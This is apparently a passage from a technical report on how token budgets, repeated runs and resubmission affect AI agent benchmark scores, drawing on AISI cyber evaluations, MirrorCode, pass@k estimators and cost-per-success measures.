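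On Humanity's Last Exam, most models' scores levelled off before 5 million tokens, but none had levelled off by 64,000. A typical published budget for this benchmark therefore stops agents while they are still improving. A budget of several million tokens would probably be enough for most of them.

### Capture-the-flag tasks at up to 50 million tokens

AISI had noticed the effect on cybersecurity tasks before it tested other subjects. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports joint work with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI raised its budget to 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in the current suite of 71.

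Success rates on these tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each further point took more tokens than the last. AISI illustrates the possible effect with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, or a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 30% to 35% would take about another 50 million tokens per run.

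Runs with the 50-million-token limit were cheap, costing about $10 each on average and never more than $60, partly because many ended early. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's hardest tasks cost more, in some cases close to $100 per run. The total becomes large mainly when an evaluator tests many models or needs more repeats to measure success precisely.

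To keep costs down, AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget with the lowest total cost per success, much like Ord's sweet spot for time horizons. That budget makes sense for buying solutions, but it is too low for measuring ability, because the success rate is still rising at that point.

### The Last Ones at up to 100 million tokens

The Last Ones simulates an attack in 32 steps that build on one another. Each step is a stage of the attack and may take an agent many actions. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. The range is useful for studying budgets because progress can be measured by the number of completed steps, even when the agent doesn't finish.

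No model that AISI tested finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluation that capped runs at 10 million tokens and scored only completed attacks would have given every model zero, however much the models differed.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compared models with up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, so much of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three complete runs.

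Later results with the same budget were higher. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. NIST, the US standards agency, found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished one run in ten, while GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. NIST's setup may differ from AISI's, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

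The averaged curves for this range are less reliable between 10 and 100 million tokens, because AISI ran Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 fifteen times each with up to 10 million tokens but only five times each with up to 100 million. If those five runs happened to be going better or worse than the others, the average would jump or drop at 10 million tokens without any sudden change in an agent's progress.

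AISI's reports also appear to disagree about Mythos Preview. In April, AISI found that the model was still progressing at 100 million tokens and expected further improvement with more. In June, McFadyen and colleagues classed it as having plateaued. The June study used the newer version, which finishes the range more often, and a run cannot progress further once it has completed all 32 steps. Sonnet 4.5's curve was also flat, but at a low score, apparently because the model could get no further.

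The classification is also very sensitive here because it is based on five runs of a single task. If one run completes one more step during the last doubling, the slope rises by at least 2 points, which is enough to class the curve as still rising. A plateau therefore means that none of the five runs completed another step between 50 and 100 million tokens. This is good evidence that those runs had stopped making progress, but five is a small sample, and further runs might behave differently.

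These success rates come from a small network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They show how progress depends on the budget there, but they can't be applied directly to a well-defended company.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks in more of its runs, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues called these reach, reliability and efficiency, and measured them separately.

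A task counts as within a model's reach if at least two of the model's runs solve it, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs that solve a task within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs. For each benchmark, the researchers regressed each quantity on the model's release date and the task's difficulty. The table shows the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, with the efficiency results converted from logarithms to percentages.

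| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | No clear change |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks it improved most on harder tasks. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is small partly because all six models could already solve 71 of its 100 tasks. By comparison, all ten models could solve only 27 of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks.

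McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models progressed mainly through reach and reliability, in the sense that those two improved on more of the benchmarks than efficiency did. Efficiency still improved considerably on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. Some of that difference comes from comparing different sets of solved tasks, but on the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest model still needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest.

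The three quantities also overlap when tokens are capped. Suppose an older model would need 60 million tokens to solve a task and its successor needs 40 million. With a cap of 50 million, only the successor solves it, and the study counts this as an improvement in reach although only efficiency has changed. Since all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, some of the 48.8-point gain in reach may be due to better efficiency.

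Averages also hide regressions on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Why a small budget can hide progress

Suppose an older model solves 40% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, while a newer one solves 50% and 70%. The newer model leads by 10 points with the smaller budget and by 25 with the larger one. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget would rank the two models correctly but miss more than half of the difference between them.

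AISI found this pattern on some of its benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, starting from the budget at which it first solved more than 5% of tasks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, ranking the models by this gain almost exactly reproduced their order of release. On both Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, the newer model gained more in 12 of the 15 pairs. About one random ordering in 15 would match the release dates at least that well, so neither result is strong evidence alone. On the other three benchmarks, newer models gained little or no more from extra tokens than older ones.

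The capture-the-flag result also agrees with earlier work by AISI and Irregular, who found that, until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the results of cybersecurity evaluations, because agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete, and this effect is again strongest for recent models.

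A small budget can also exaggerate a newer model's lead rather than understate it. Newer models tend to start solving tasks with fewer tokens, so a very tight cap may stop an older model before it has solved anything, while a newer one has already finished the easy tasks. Which effect is larger depends on the cap and the benchmark, so we can't assume that every old comparison understates progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range, which reveals both effects.

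### One scaffold, a sample of tasks and the best submission

AISI used one simple scaffold throughout the main experiment. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound, since a more elaborate scaffold might get more out of the same models. That is reasonable for the scores at the cap but not for the gains from a larger budget, because a better scaffold could also raise the scores at small budgets and leave less to gain. This happened with SWE-agent when a better search tool stopped it from using up its budget on paging through results.

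AISI also used only a sample of the tasks from most of the benchmarks. It used 100 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro problems, for example, so its scores can't be compared directly with those on a leaderboard. Sampling matters less for measuring the effect of the budget, because every budget was applied to the same tasks. The FrontierMath problems are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training, which could account for part of the very large difference between generations on that benchmark.

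The curves use each run's best submission, so a user who has to rely on the agent's final answer should expect lower scores on most of the benchmarks.

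## Why longer tasks need larger budgets

On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, success kept rising up to 50 million tokens per run, while on HealthBench it levelled off almost immediately. One likely reason is that some benchmarks mix short tasks with long ones. Long tasks need more tokens, so each increase in the budget lets agents finish a few more of them. A fixed cap therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first, which shortens the agents' measured time horizons.

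### Tokens and human working time

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI compared the tokens an agent needs for a task with the time a skilled person needs. For each task, it used the token count of the successful run that needed the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The comparison covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The software runs came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the capture-the-flag runs came from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

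In both fields, tasks that take people longer also took agents more tokens. The cheapest run contains less waste than a typical one, so AISI attributes the pattern mainly to the work that a task requires. It describes the relation as a power law,

b = aTᵖ,

where b is the fewest tokens, T is the human time, a is a constant and p is the exponent. AISI's fits give an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At those values, a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

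Those exponents are lower than the agent loop might suggest. Until compaction begins, total tokens grow with about the square of the number of steps. If AISI counted the resent history here, as it did in its study of seven benchmarks, the number of steps grows only as task length to the power of about 0.35 to 0.5, so a task a hundred times longer would take five to ten times as many steps. This is plausible, because METR finds that agents take fewer actions than people. Agents often write code in one go and have less to look up.

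### The exponent and AISI's own examples

AISI illustrates the relation with three examples. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week of work. Between a minute and an hour, human time rises 60-fold and tokens rise about 1,000-fold, so the exponent would be

p = log 1,000 / log 60 ≈ 1.7.

Between an hour and a 40-hour week, it would be about 1.9. The table shows what AISI's fitted exponents predict if an hour-long task needs 2 million tokens.

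| Human time | AISI's example | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Thousands | 110,000 | 33,000 |
| 1 hour | Millions | 2 million | 2 million |
| 40 hours | Billions | 26 million | 80 million |

The first two examples fit an exponent of 1.0 if "thousands" can mean tens of thousands. The third doesn't fit on any ordinary reading, because even if an hour-long task needed 9 million tokens, an exponent of 1.0 would give only 360 million for a week-long task.

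AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming, so the reason for the mismatch is unclear. The examples may describe typical runs instead of the cheapest ones. The one-week figure for cyber tasks is also an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes a person 12 hours.

The fitted exponent could be too low. A task enters the comparison only if some agent solved it, so long tasks that need more than the cap are missing, and the long tasks that remain are those that need smaller budgets. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 METR tasks, 17 more than AISI plotted, and some of the missing tasks may be ones that no agent had solved. Errors in the human times would also lower the exponent. On the other hand, agents solve short tasks far more often, so the successful run that used the least budget on a short task is likely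 to be an unusually lucky one. This makes short tasks appear to need less budget than they do, which raises the exponent.

For anyone who wants to replace human work with an agent, the exponent p determines how the agent's cost per hour of human work changes as tasks get longer. At a constant price per token, that cost is proportional to Tᵖ⁻¹. Between a one-hour task and a 40-hour task, it falls to a third if p is 0.7, stays the same if p is 1.0, and rises 13-fold if p is 1.7. AISI's figures support the conclusion that longer tasks need more tokens, but they are too inconsistent for calculating the budget for a week-long task.

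### Why a benchmark's curve can rise steadily

Suppose that each task needs a certain number of tokens and that the agent solves it whenever the budget is at least that large. The success rate at budget B is then the share of tasks that need B tokens or fewer. If the requirements lie evenly on a logarithmic scale between b_min and b_max, that share is

y(B) = log(B / b_min) / log(b_max / b_min).

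Doubling B always adds log 2 to the numerator, so each doubling adds the same number of percentage points. The curve is therefore a straight line when B is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. The shortest needs 0.1 million tokens, and each task after it needs twice as many as the one before, up to 51.2 million. A second benchmark has ten tasks similar in length to one another, which need from 1.0 million to 1.9 million tokens in steps of 0.1 million.

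| Budget, million tokens | Solved, mixed lengths | Solved, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 5 | 7 |
| 3.2 | 6 | 10 |
| 6.4 | 7 | 10 |
| 12.8 | 8 | 10 |
| 25.6 | 9 | 10 |
| 51.2 | 10 | 10 |

The first curve rises by 10 points each time the budget doubles, while the second jumps from 0 to 100%. The agent can solve every task in both benchmarks, so the curves differ only because of the mix of tasks. In the mixed benchmark, the last task needs slightly more tokens than the other nine combined.

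Under the power law, log b = log a + p log T, so tasks spread evenly over the logarithm of human time T are also spread evenly over the logarithm of the budget b they need. In a benchmark with tasks spread this way from one minute to 12 hours, each doubling of the budget would add about 10.5 percentage points to the success rate if the exponent p were 1.0, and about 6 if it were 1.7.

Real curves are smoother than this example because an agent doesn't need exactly the same number of tokens each time it solves a task. A benchmark of similar tasks therefore gives an S-shaped curve instead of a sudden jump. If the agent could never solve three of the ten similar tasks, the curve would level off at 70%. If most tasks were about the same length and a few were much longer, the curve would rise quickly and then slowly.

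METR notes that many published results show a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis, but that some benchmarks may follow no consistent pattern. A spread of task lengths can produce such a line, as the derivation shows, but a rising curve can also have other causes. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, part of the gain that McFadyen and colleagues found came from letting agents resubmit after a wrong answer.

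### Time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

Evaluators estimate an agent's time horizon from a curve of success rate against task length. A cap that stops agents mainly on long tasks lowers the long-task end of that curve. AISI measured the effect on the 80% horizon for its cyber tasks. For each budget, it counted only the successes achieved within that budget and refitted the curve. With 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

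The firm Lyptus Research found a similar result using 291 tasks and timings of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the firm's figures for GPT-5.3 Codex, which use a 50% horizon.

| Measurement | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, current frontier | 2 hours at 2.5 million | 14 hours at 50 million | 1.5 |
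| AISI, one recent model | 40 minutes at 2.5 million | 4 hours at 50 million | 1.7 |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.1 hours at 2 million | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 1.3 |

Each exponent in the last column is the logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the horizon grew, assuming that only the cap limits the horizon. All three are above the 0.7 to 1.0 that AISI found for the cheapest runs. With an exponent of 1.0, twenty times the budget would have lengthened the frontier horizon twentyfold instead of sevenfold.

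The gap is understandable because a horizon depends on how reliably one model succeeds, not on the luckiest run by any model. To succeed 80% of the time, an agent needs enough tokens for its slow runs too. It also fails some long tasks because it lacks the ability, which no budget can fix. The cheapest run is therefore a poor guide to the budget an evaluation needs.

Models also seem to improve faster when they have larger budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the trend in cyber horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, it had estimated that horizons at the smaller budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that were still the trend at the smaller budget, horizons would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one, and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. These figures are only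 illustrative, because AISI doesn't give a doubling time for the larger budget, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded the 4.7-month trend.

The 14-hour horizon is much less certain than the direction of the effect. It is longer than any task in the suite, so estimating it requires extending the fitted curve past the data. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has only a few human timings for them. Across the whole suite, AISI timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

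AISI could not at first calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap because the strongest models rarely fail even the longest tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the cap, and the sixth every time without it. If a model never fails the longest tasks, the data cannot show where its success rate would start to fall. AISI's later estimates use a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and can still produce a horizon in such cases. For the strongest models, that horizon may depend as much on the penalty as on the runs. METR corrected its own horizons in March 2026 because of a mistake in this kind of penalty.

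Letting the cap grow with the length of the task is one way to avoid penalising long tasks. In its July note on metrics, METR calls it a natural choice to spend as much on the agent as on paying a person to do the same task. If the person earns $150 an hour, a six-minute task would have a budget of $15 and a 12-hour task $1,800. Most agents would use only a fraction of this, so the average cost could be far lower.

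### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, tests agents on work that would take people weeks. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original program, read the documentation and test its own version against example cases. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's on every test.

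The 25 programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* range from small utilities to large toolkits and interpreters. One is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code. *MirrorCode* estimates that a person would take 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, although the best versions still failed one of 2,001 tests. At 40 hours a week, that is between about 40 cents and $3 per hour of human work. Epoch AI says many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task. The gotree run cost at least 25 times that, so those benchmarks would have stopped the agent early on.

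The token budgets are correspondingly large. In the main study, Epoch AI allowed 1 billion tokens per run on all but the largest programs, with no time limit. According to AISI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. If that work would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, a billion tokens is between 1.5 and 12.5 million per human hour. The Last Ones, with its 20 expert hours and minimum of 30 million tokens, comes to at least 1.5 million per hour. These figures are consistent with tokens growing in proportion to human time or somewhat faster, but the estimates of human time are too wide to be more exact.

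A large budget was not enough for the hardest programs. At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model rebuilt the small programs reliably and none rebuilt a large one. The 19-day run cost $2,600 and was on one of the largest tasks, so it presumably failed.

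Budget limits may still have caused some of those failures. When Epoch AI published its first results in April, agents were still making progress on harder programs when they reached their token limits, according to the announcement reproduced in *Links for 2026-04-12* (axisofordinary, 2026). Failed attempts in June also typically passed 90% or more of the tests. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days per run. That time limit would have stopped the 19-day run little more than a third of the way through, probably long before it reached the token limit.

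MirrorCode is an unusually favourable case for large budgets because the original program is an exact specification and the agent can check its work any number of times. The programs are also open source, so models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI tested for this and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. It concludes that memorization does not explain most of the results but may contribute to them.

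### How well human time predicts the budget

The time a task takes a human is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an agent. METR assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They studied success rates, not tokens, so the number of tokens needed may still rise between 2 and 30 minutes. But their result is a reason to be careful about applying a single power law to tasks of all lengths.

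Individual tasks also vary considerably around AISI's trend, so human time can roughly indicate the budget a set of tasks needs but is unreliable for any one task. AISI has tested the relation only in software and cybersecurity, where programs can check the results. There is no evidence yet on how many tokens an agent would need for work in which a person mainly reads or waits for an experiment. AISI also expects the number of tokens needed to change as models become more efficient.

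Reaching the token limit on a hard task doesn't always mean that the agent needed more tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a model called Model E reached its limit on about 81% of the cybersecurity tasks it failed in Cybench. Yet its success rate barely rose across the simulated budgets, and 5 million tokens gave almost no additional benefit, apparently because the model used the tokens without getting closer to a solution. Still, agents solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, so a test that stops at 5 million could miss such successes.

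## One long run or many short ones

An agent that keeps using tokens without getting closer to a solution may do better by starting again. The same money can pay for one long run or several short ones. Which is better depends on how often a short run succeeds on each task, and on whether anyone can tell which run succeeded.

### The chance that at least one run succeeds

The probability that at least one of k independent runs solves a task is called pass@k. If each run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

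pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a $1 run solves a task 20% of the time and a $4 run solves it 40% of the time. Four $1 runs all fail with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so at least one of them succeeds 59% of the time. The $4 run would need a 59% success rate to be as good a use of the money.

In practice p is unknown, and evaluators have to estimate pass@k from N runs of which C succeeded. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the standard estimator

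pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k).

The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the N are all failures. With two successes in ten runs, the estimated chance of at least one success in four runs is 1 − 70/210, or 67%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the first formula gives 59%. Estimates made that way are too low on average, because a success count that is low by chance lowers the result more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it.

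### Why the formula fails on a benchmark average

The formula is correct for one task with a known success rate, but it can be badly wrong when applied to a benchmark's average. Suppose a $1 run always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. The average is 20%, but four runs per task still solve only 20% of the tasks, not the 59% the formula gives.

Now suppose a $4 run always solves two tasks in five and never solves the others. The averages are still 20% and 40%, as in the first example, but one $4 run now solves twice as many tasks as four $1 runs. So average scores at two budgets aren't enough to decide whether to split a budget. The evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task and average the results. Applying the pass@k formula to the average success rate gives an upper limit, which is exact only if the agent is equally likely to solve every task.

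Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a real example from a set of 48 very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight in the two runs combined. The formula predicts about 11 from the average success rate of 12.5%. One run used the web app and the other used Epoch AI's own scaffold, which should if anything have made the two sets of solved problems overlap less.

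### The best cost limit for each run

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a rule for spending a fixed budget on one problem. A budget of B dollars pays for B/c runs at c dollars each. The logarithm of the probability that they all fail is

(B/c) ln(1 − p).

Since B is the same for every option, the best kind of run is the one with the largest −ln(1 − p)/c, which is the fall in log failure probability per dollar. In the first example, this is 0.22 for the $1 run and 0.13 for the $4 run. Mixing the two can't beat $1 runs alone, because each dollar spent on a $4 run lowers the log failure probability by less. The rule assumes that the budget is large enough, compared with the cost of a run, that leftover money doesn't matter.

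The same rule can set the cost limit for each run. The table extends the example to four limits for one agent on one task.

| Cost per run | Success of one run | Fall in log failure probability per dollar | Success with $4 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 5% | 0.10 | 34% |
| $1 | 20% | 0.22 | 59% |
| $2 | 33% | 0.20 | 55% |
| $4 | 40% | 0.13 | 40% |

An agent limited to 50 cents has little left after reading the code, while one limited to $4 spends much of its money after its success rate has begun to level off. If the success rate p levels off below 100%, −ln(1 − p) stops growing while the cost keeps rising, so the best limit is finite.

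Dong and Shigida found that a finite cost limit worked best when they ran SWE-agent on a programming-contest problem. The exact value of that limit is probably uncertain. In their measurements, the log of the agent's failure probability changed almost in proportion to the cost limit, so limits near the best one would do about as well.

Their main experiment used 216 problems from Codeforces, a contest site that judges solutions automatically. They compared three ways to spend up to $2 per problem: repeated single calls to the model without tools, one SWE-agent run, and three SWE-agent runs with a third of the money each. Repeated single calls solved the most problems for every model and at every difficulty level. Single calls also did best at an equal number of model calls, so the cost of re-reading a long history doesn't explain the result.

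Dong and Shigida used GPT-4.1 to classify the agents' weaknesses, and the most common classification was failure to design an efficient algorithm. In other cases the agent kept making small changes to an approach that could not work. A fresh call can help on such problems because it starts without the earlier wrong idea.

The result probably doesn't extend to repairing software. A contest problem fits in one prompt, whereas an agent repairing a large program first has to find the relevant code. Dong and Shigida make this distinction, and they tested only one agent scaffold. Their rule also covers only a single problem with a fixed success rate. Across a benchmark, some tasks may suit short runs and others long ones, so a mix of both can be best.

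### Cost per success

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures the average cost of a correct solution. If runs are independent, the first success takes 1/p runs on average, so the expected cost is c/p. In the first example, this "cost of pass" is $5 with $1 runs and $10 with $4 runs, so the $1 runs are the better choice, as they are under Dong and Shigida's rule. The two measures nearly always agree when p is small, because −ln(1 − p) is then close to p.

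They can conflict when success is likely. For example, a buyer who has $4 and stops at the first success might choose between $1 runs that succeed 50% of the time and $2 runs that succeed 90% of the time.

| | $1 run, 50% | $2 run, 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of pass | $2.00 | $2.22 |
| Fall in log failure probability per dollar | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| Success within $4 | 94% | 99% |
| Average spending within $4 | $1.88 | $2.20 |

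The cost of pass is a suitable measure for someone who can keep trying until a run succeeds and wants to pay as little as possible. If the budget is fixed and this particular task matters, the $2 run is better.

When p is zero, the cost of pass is infinite. Tasks with a p of zero also make averages misleading. If a $1 run always solves one-fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, dividing total spending by the number of solved tasks gives $5 per solved task. But each solvable task costs only $1, and repeating the run will never solve the others. Erol and colleagues avoid infinite values by including the cost of a human expert, whom they assume to be almost always right, and using the cheaper option for each problem.

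They also tested two common ways of spending more on a question, using models from 2024 and early 2025. In majority voting, the model answers several times and its most common answer is used. Unlike pass@k, this method has to choose an answer without knowing which ones are correct. In self-refinement, the model criticises and revises its own answer. In most cases, neither method improved accuracy enough to justify its cost.

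### Finding a solution and picking it out

In 2024, Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, up to 250 times on each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. A single run solved 15.9% of the tasks. At least one of 250 runs succeeded on 56% of them, while the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. Agents now do far better in one run, so these percentages are dated, but the increase with repeated runs is still instructive.

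Applying the pass@k formula to the average single-run success rate of 15.9% predicts that five runs would solve 58% of tasks. Five runs actually solved 29.6%, and it took 250 to reach 56%. Gains slowed because early runs solved the easier tasks and later ones mostly retried tasks with very low success rates.

Five runs per task cost $10.80 for the whole set, less than one run per task with GPT-4o ($39, 24.0% solved) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ($51, 26.7% solved). At the same price per run, 250 runs per task would cost $540. The first five runs cost 12 cents per solved task, while the other 245 would cost about $6.70 for each additional task solved.

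A task counts towards the 56% if any of its 250 proposed fixes passes the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a new bug would have 250 proposed fixes and might have no test that identifies the right one. Brown and colleagues didn't measure the gap between generating a correct answer and picking it out on SWE-bench, but they did on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the share answered correctly by the best method of picking an answer without a verifier rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

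Majority voting can't select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, because one appearance doesn't change which answer is most common. The other methods used a reward model, which is trained to score answers, and they levelled off too. The extra runs therefore produced correct answers that these methods couldn't pick out from the wrong ones.

Even when tests are available, they need to be more accurate as the number of runs grows. If a test independently accepts each incorrect solution with a 1% probability, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 incorrect solutions will pass. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, Brown and colleagues found tests that could give different results for the same fix. Their results were similar without these tasks, so these inconsistent tests don't explain most of the gain.

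### Ten runs against one with the same token budget

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared long and short runs on the five benchmarks in their main experiment. They used the logs of their long runs to calculate how many tasks an agent would solve in one run with the whole token budget, or in ten runs with a tenth of it each. The last column shows the total budget at which ten runs began to solve more tasks than one.

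| Benchmark | Total budget, tokens | One run | Ten runs | Gain, points | Ten runs better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | 9–10 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | 219,000 |
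| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | 23,000 |

Splitting the token budget into separate runs helped at much smaller budgets on the two question sets, where the agent has no code to explore. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting it into ten runs helped only when each run had at least 2.3 million tokens. With fewer tokens, too much work was left unfinished for the extra attempts to make up for it.

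Short runs also fit more steps into the same number of tokens, because each step resends less history. At 500 new tokens per step, a 10-million-token run has about 200 steps, while ten 1-million-token runs have about 63 each, or 630 in total. At the discounted prices used earlier for Claude Opus 5.5, one 250-step run costs about as much as twelve 50-step runs. However, each new run spends some of its steps finding the relevant code again.

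The large gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes partly from using more tokens. The ten runs together had the same token budget as the single run, but 98% of the runs without feedback on this benchmark ended early because the agent kept submitting the same answer. A single run therefore often left much of its budget unused, while ten runs could use more of it. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback used all their tokens, so token use was closer to equal between the single run and the ten runs.

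The HealthBench gain needs even more caution. For this analysis, the researchers counted a reply as successful if it scored at least 0.38, the median of the runs' best scores. When they checked the grader against two stronger models, 17% of its scores were more than 0.2 too high and 18% were more than 0.2 too low. They argue that such errors cancel out on average, but pass@10 needs only one success in ten runs, so one score that is too high can create a success even if other runs' scores are too low.

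Newer models gained less from splitting. On Terminal-Bench, the newer model had the smaller gain in about 13 of the 15 pairs of models, and on SWE-Bench Pro in about 10 of 15. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten runs than with one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on Terminal-Bench. Becker's example of RE-Bench scores from METR that kept rising with repeated attempts also involved older models.

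McFadyen and colleagues suggest that newer models make better use of a long run. Newer models also solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves less to gain. The evidence for individual benchmarks is thin because it covers only six models. On the 12 FrontierMath problems, the average gain of 2.8 percentage points amounts to two more successes among 72 combinations of model and problem.

### Submitting again within a run

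An agent can also try again without starting over, as AISI's agents did when they resubmitted answers within a run. The table shows how much the success rate rose from the first submission to the agent's best result, and how many submissions the agent needed for 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, points | Gain with feedback, points | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
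|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +8.4 | +12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 12 / 13 |

On most of these benchmarks, a few submissions gave nearly all the gain, so allowing three or four captures most of it. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, agents kept finding new answers after learning that one was wrong, and feedback almost tripled the gain. In a regression, feedback had a clear effect on eventual success only for this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro.

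The gains from resubmission are separate from those of splitting the budget, because the single run in that comparison could already submit many times. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission captured most of the gain from further attempts, and fresh runs added only 2.8 points. An agent that resubmits keeps what it has learned about the code, which is especially useful when most of the work was finding the fault.

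Even without feedback to the agent, the gain depends on a verifier that can pick each run's best submission. In a small pilot, the researchers had a language model choose the submission instead, which recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks. Feedback is realistic for code with good tests, but a person asking a hard question usually can't tell the agent whether its answer is right.

### FrontierMath Erdős

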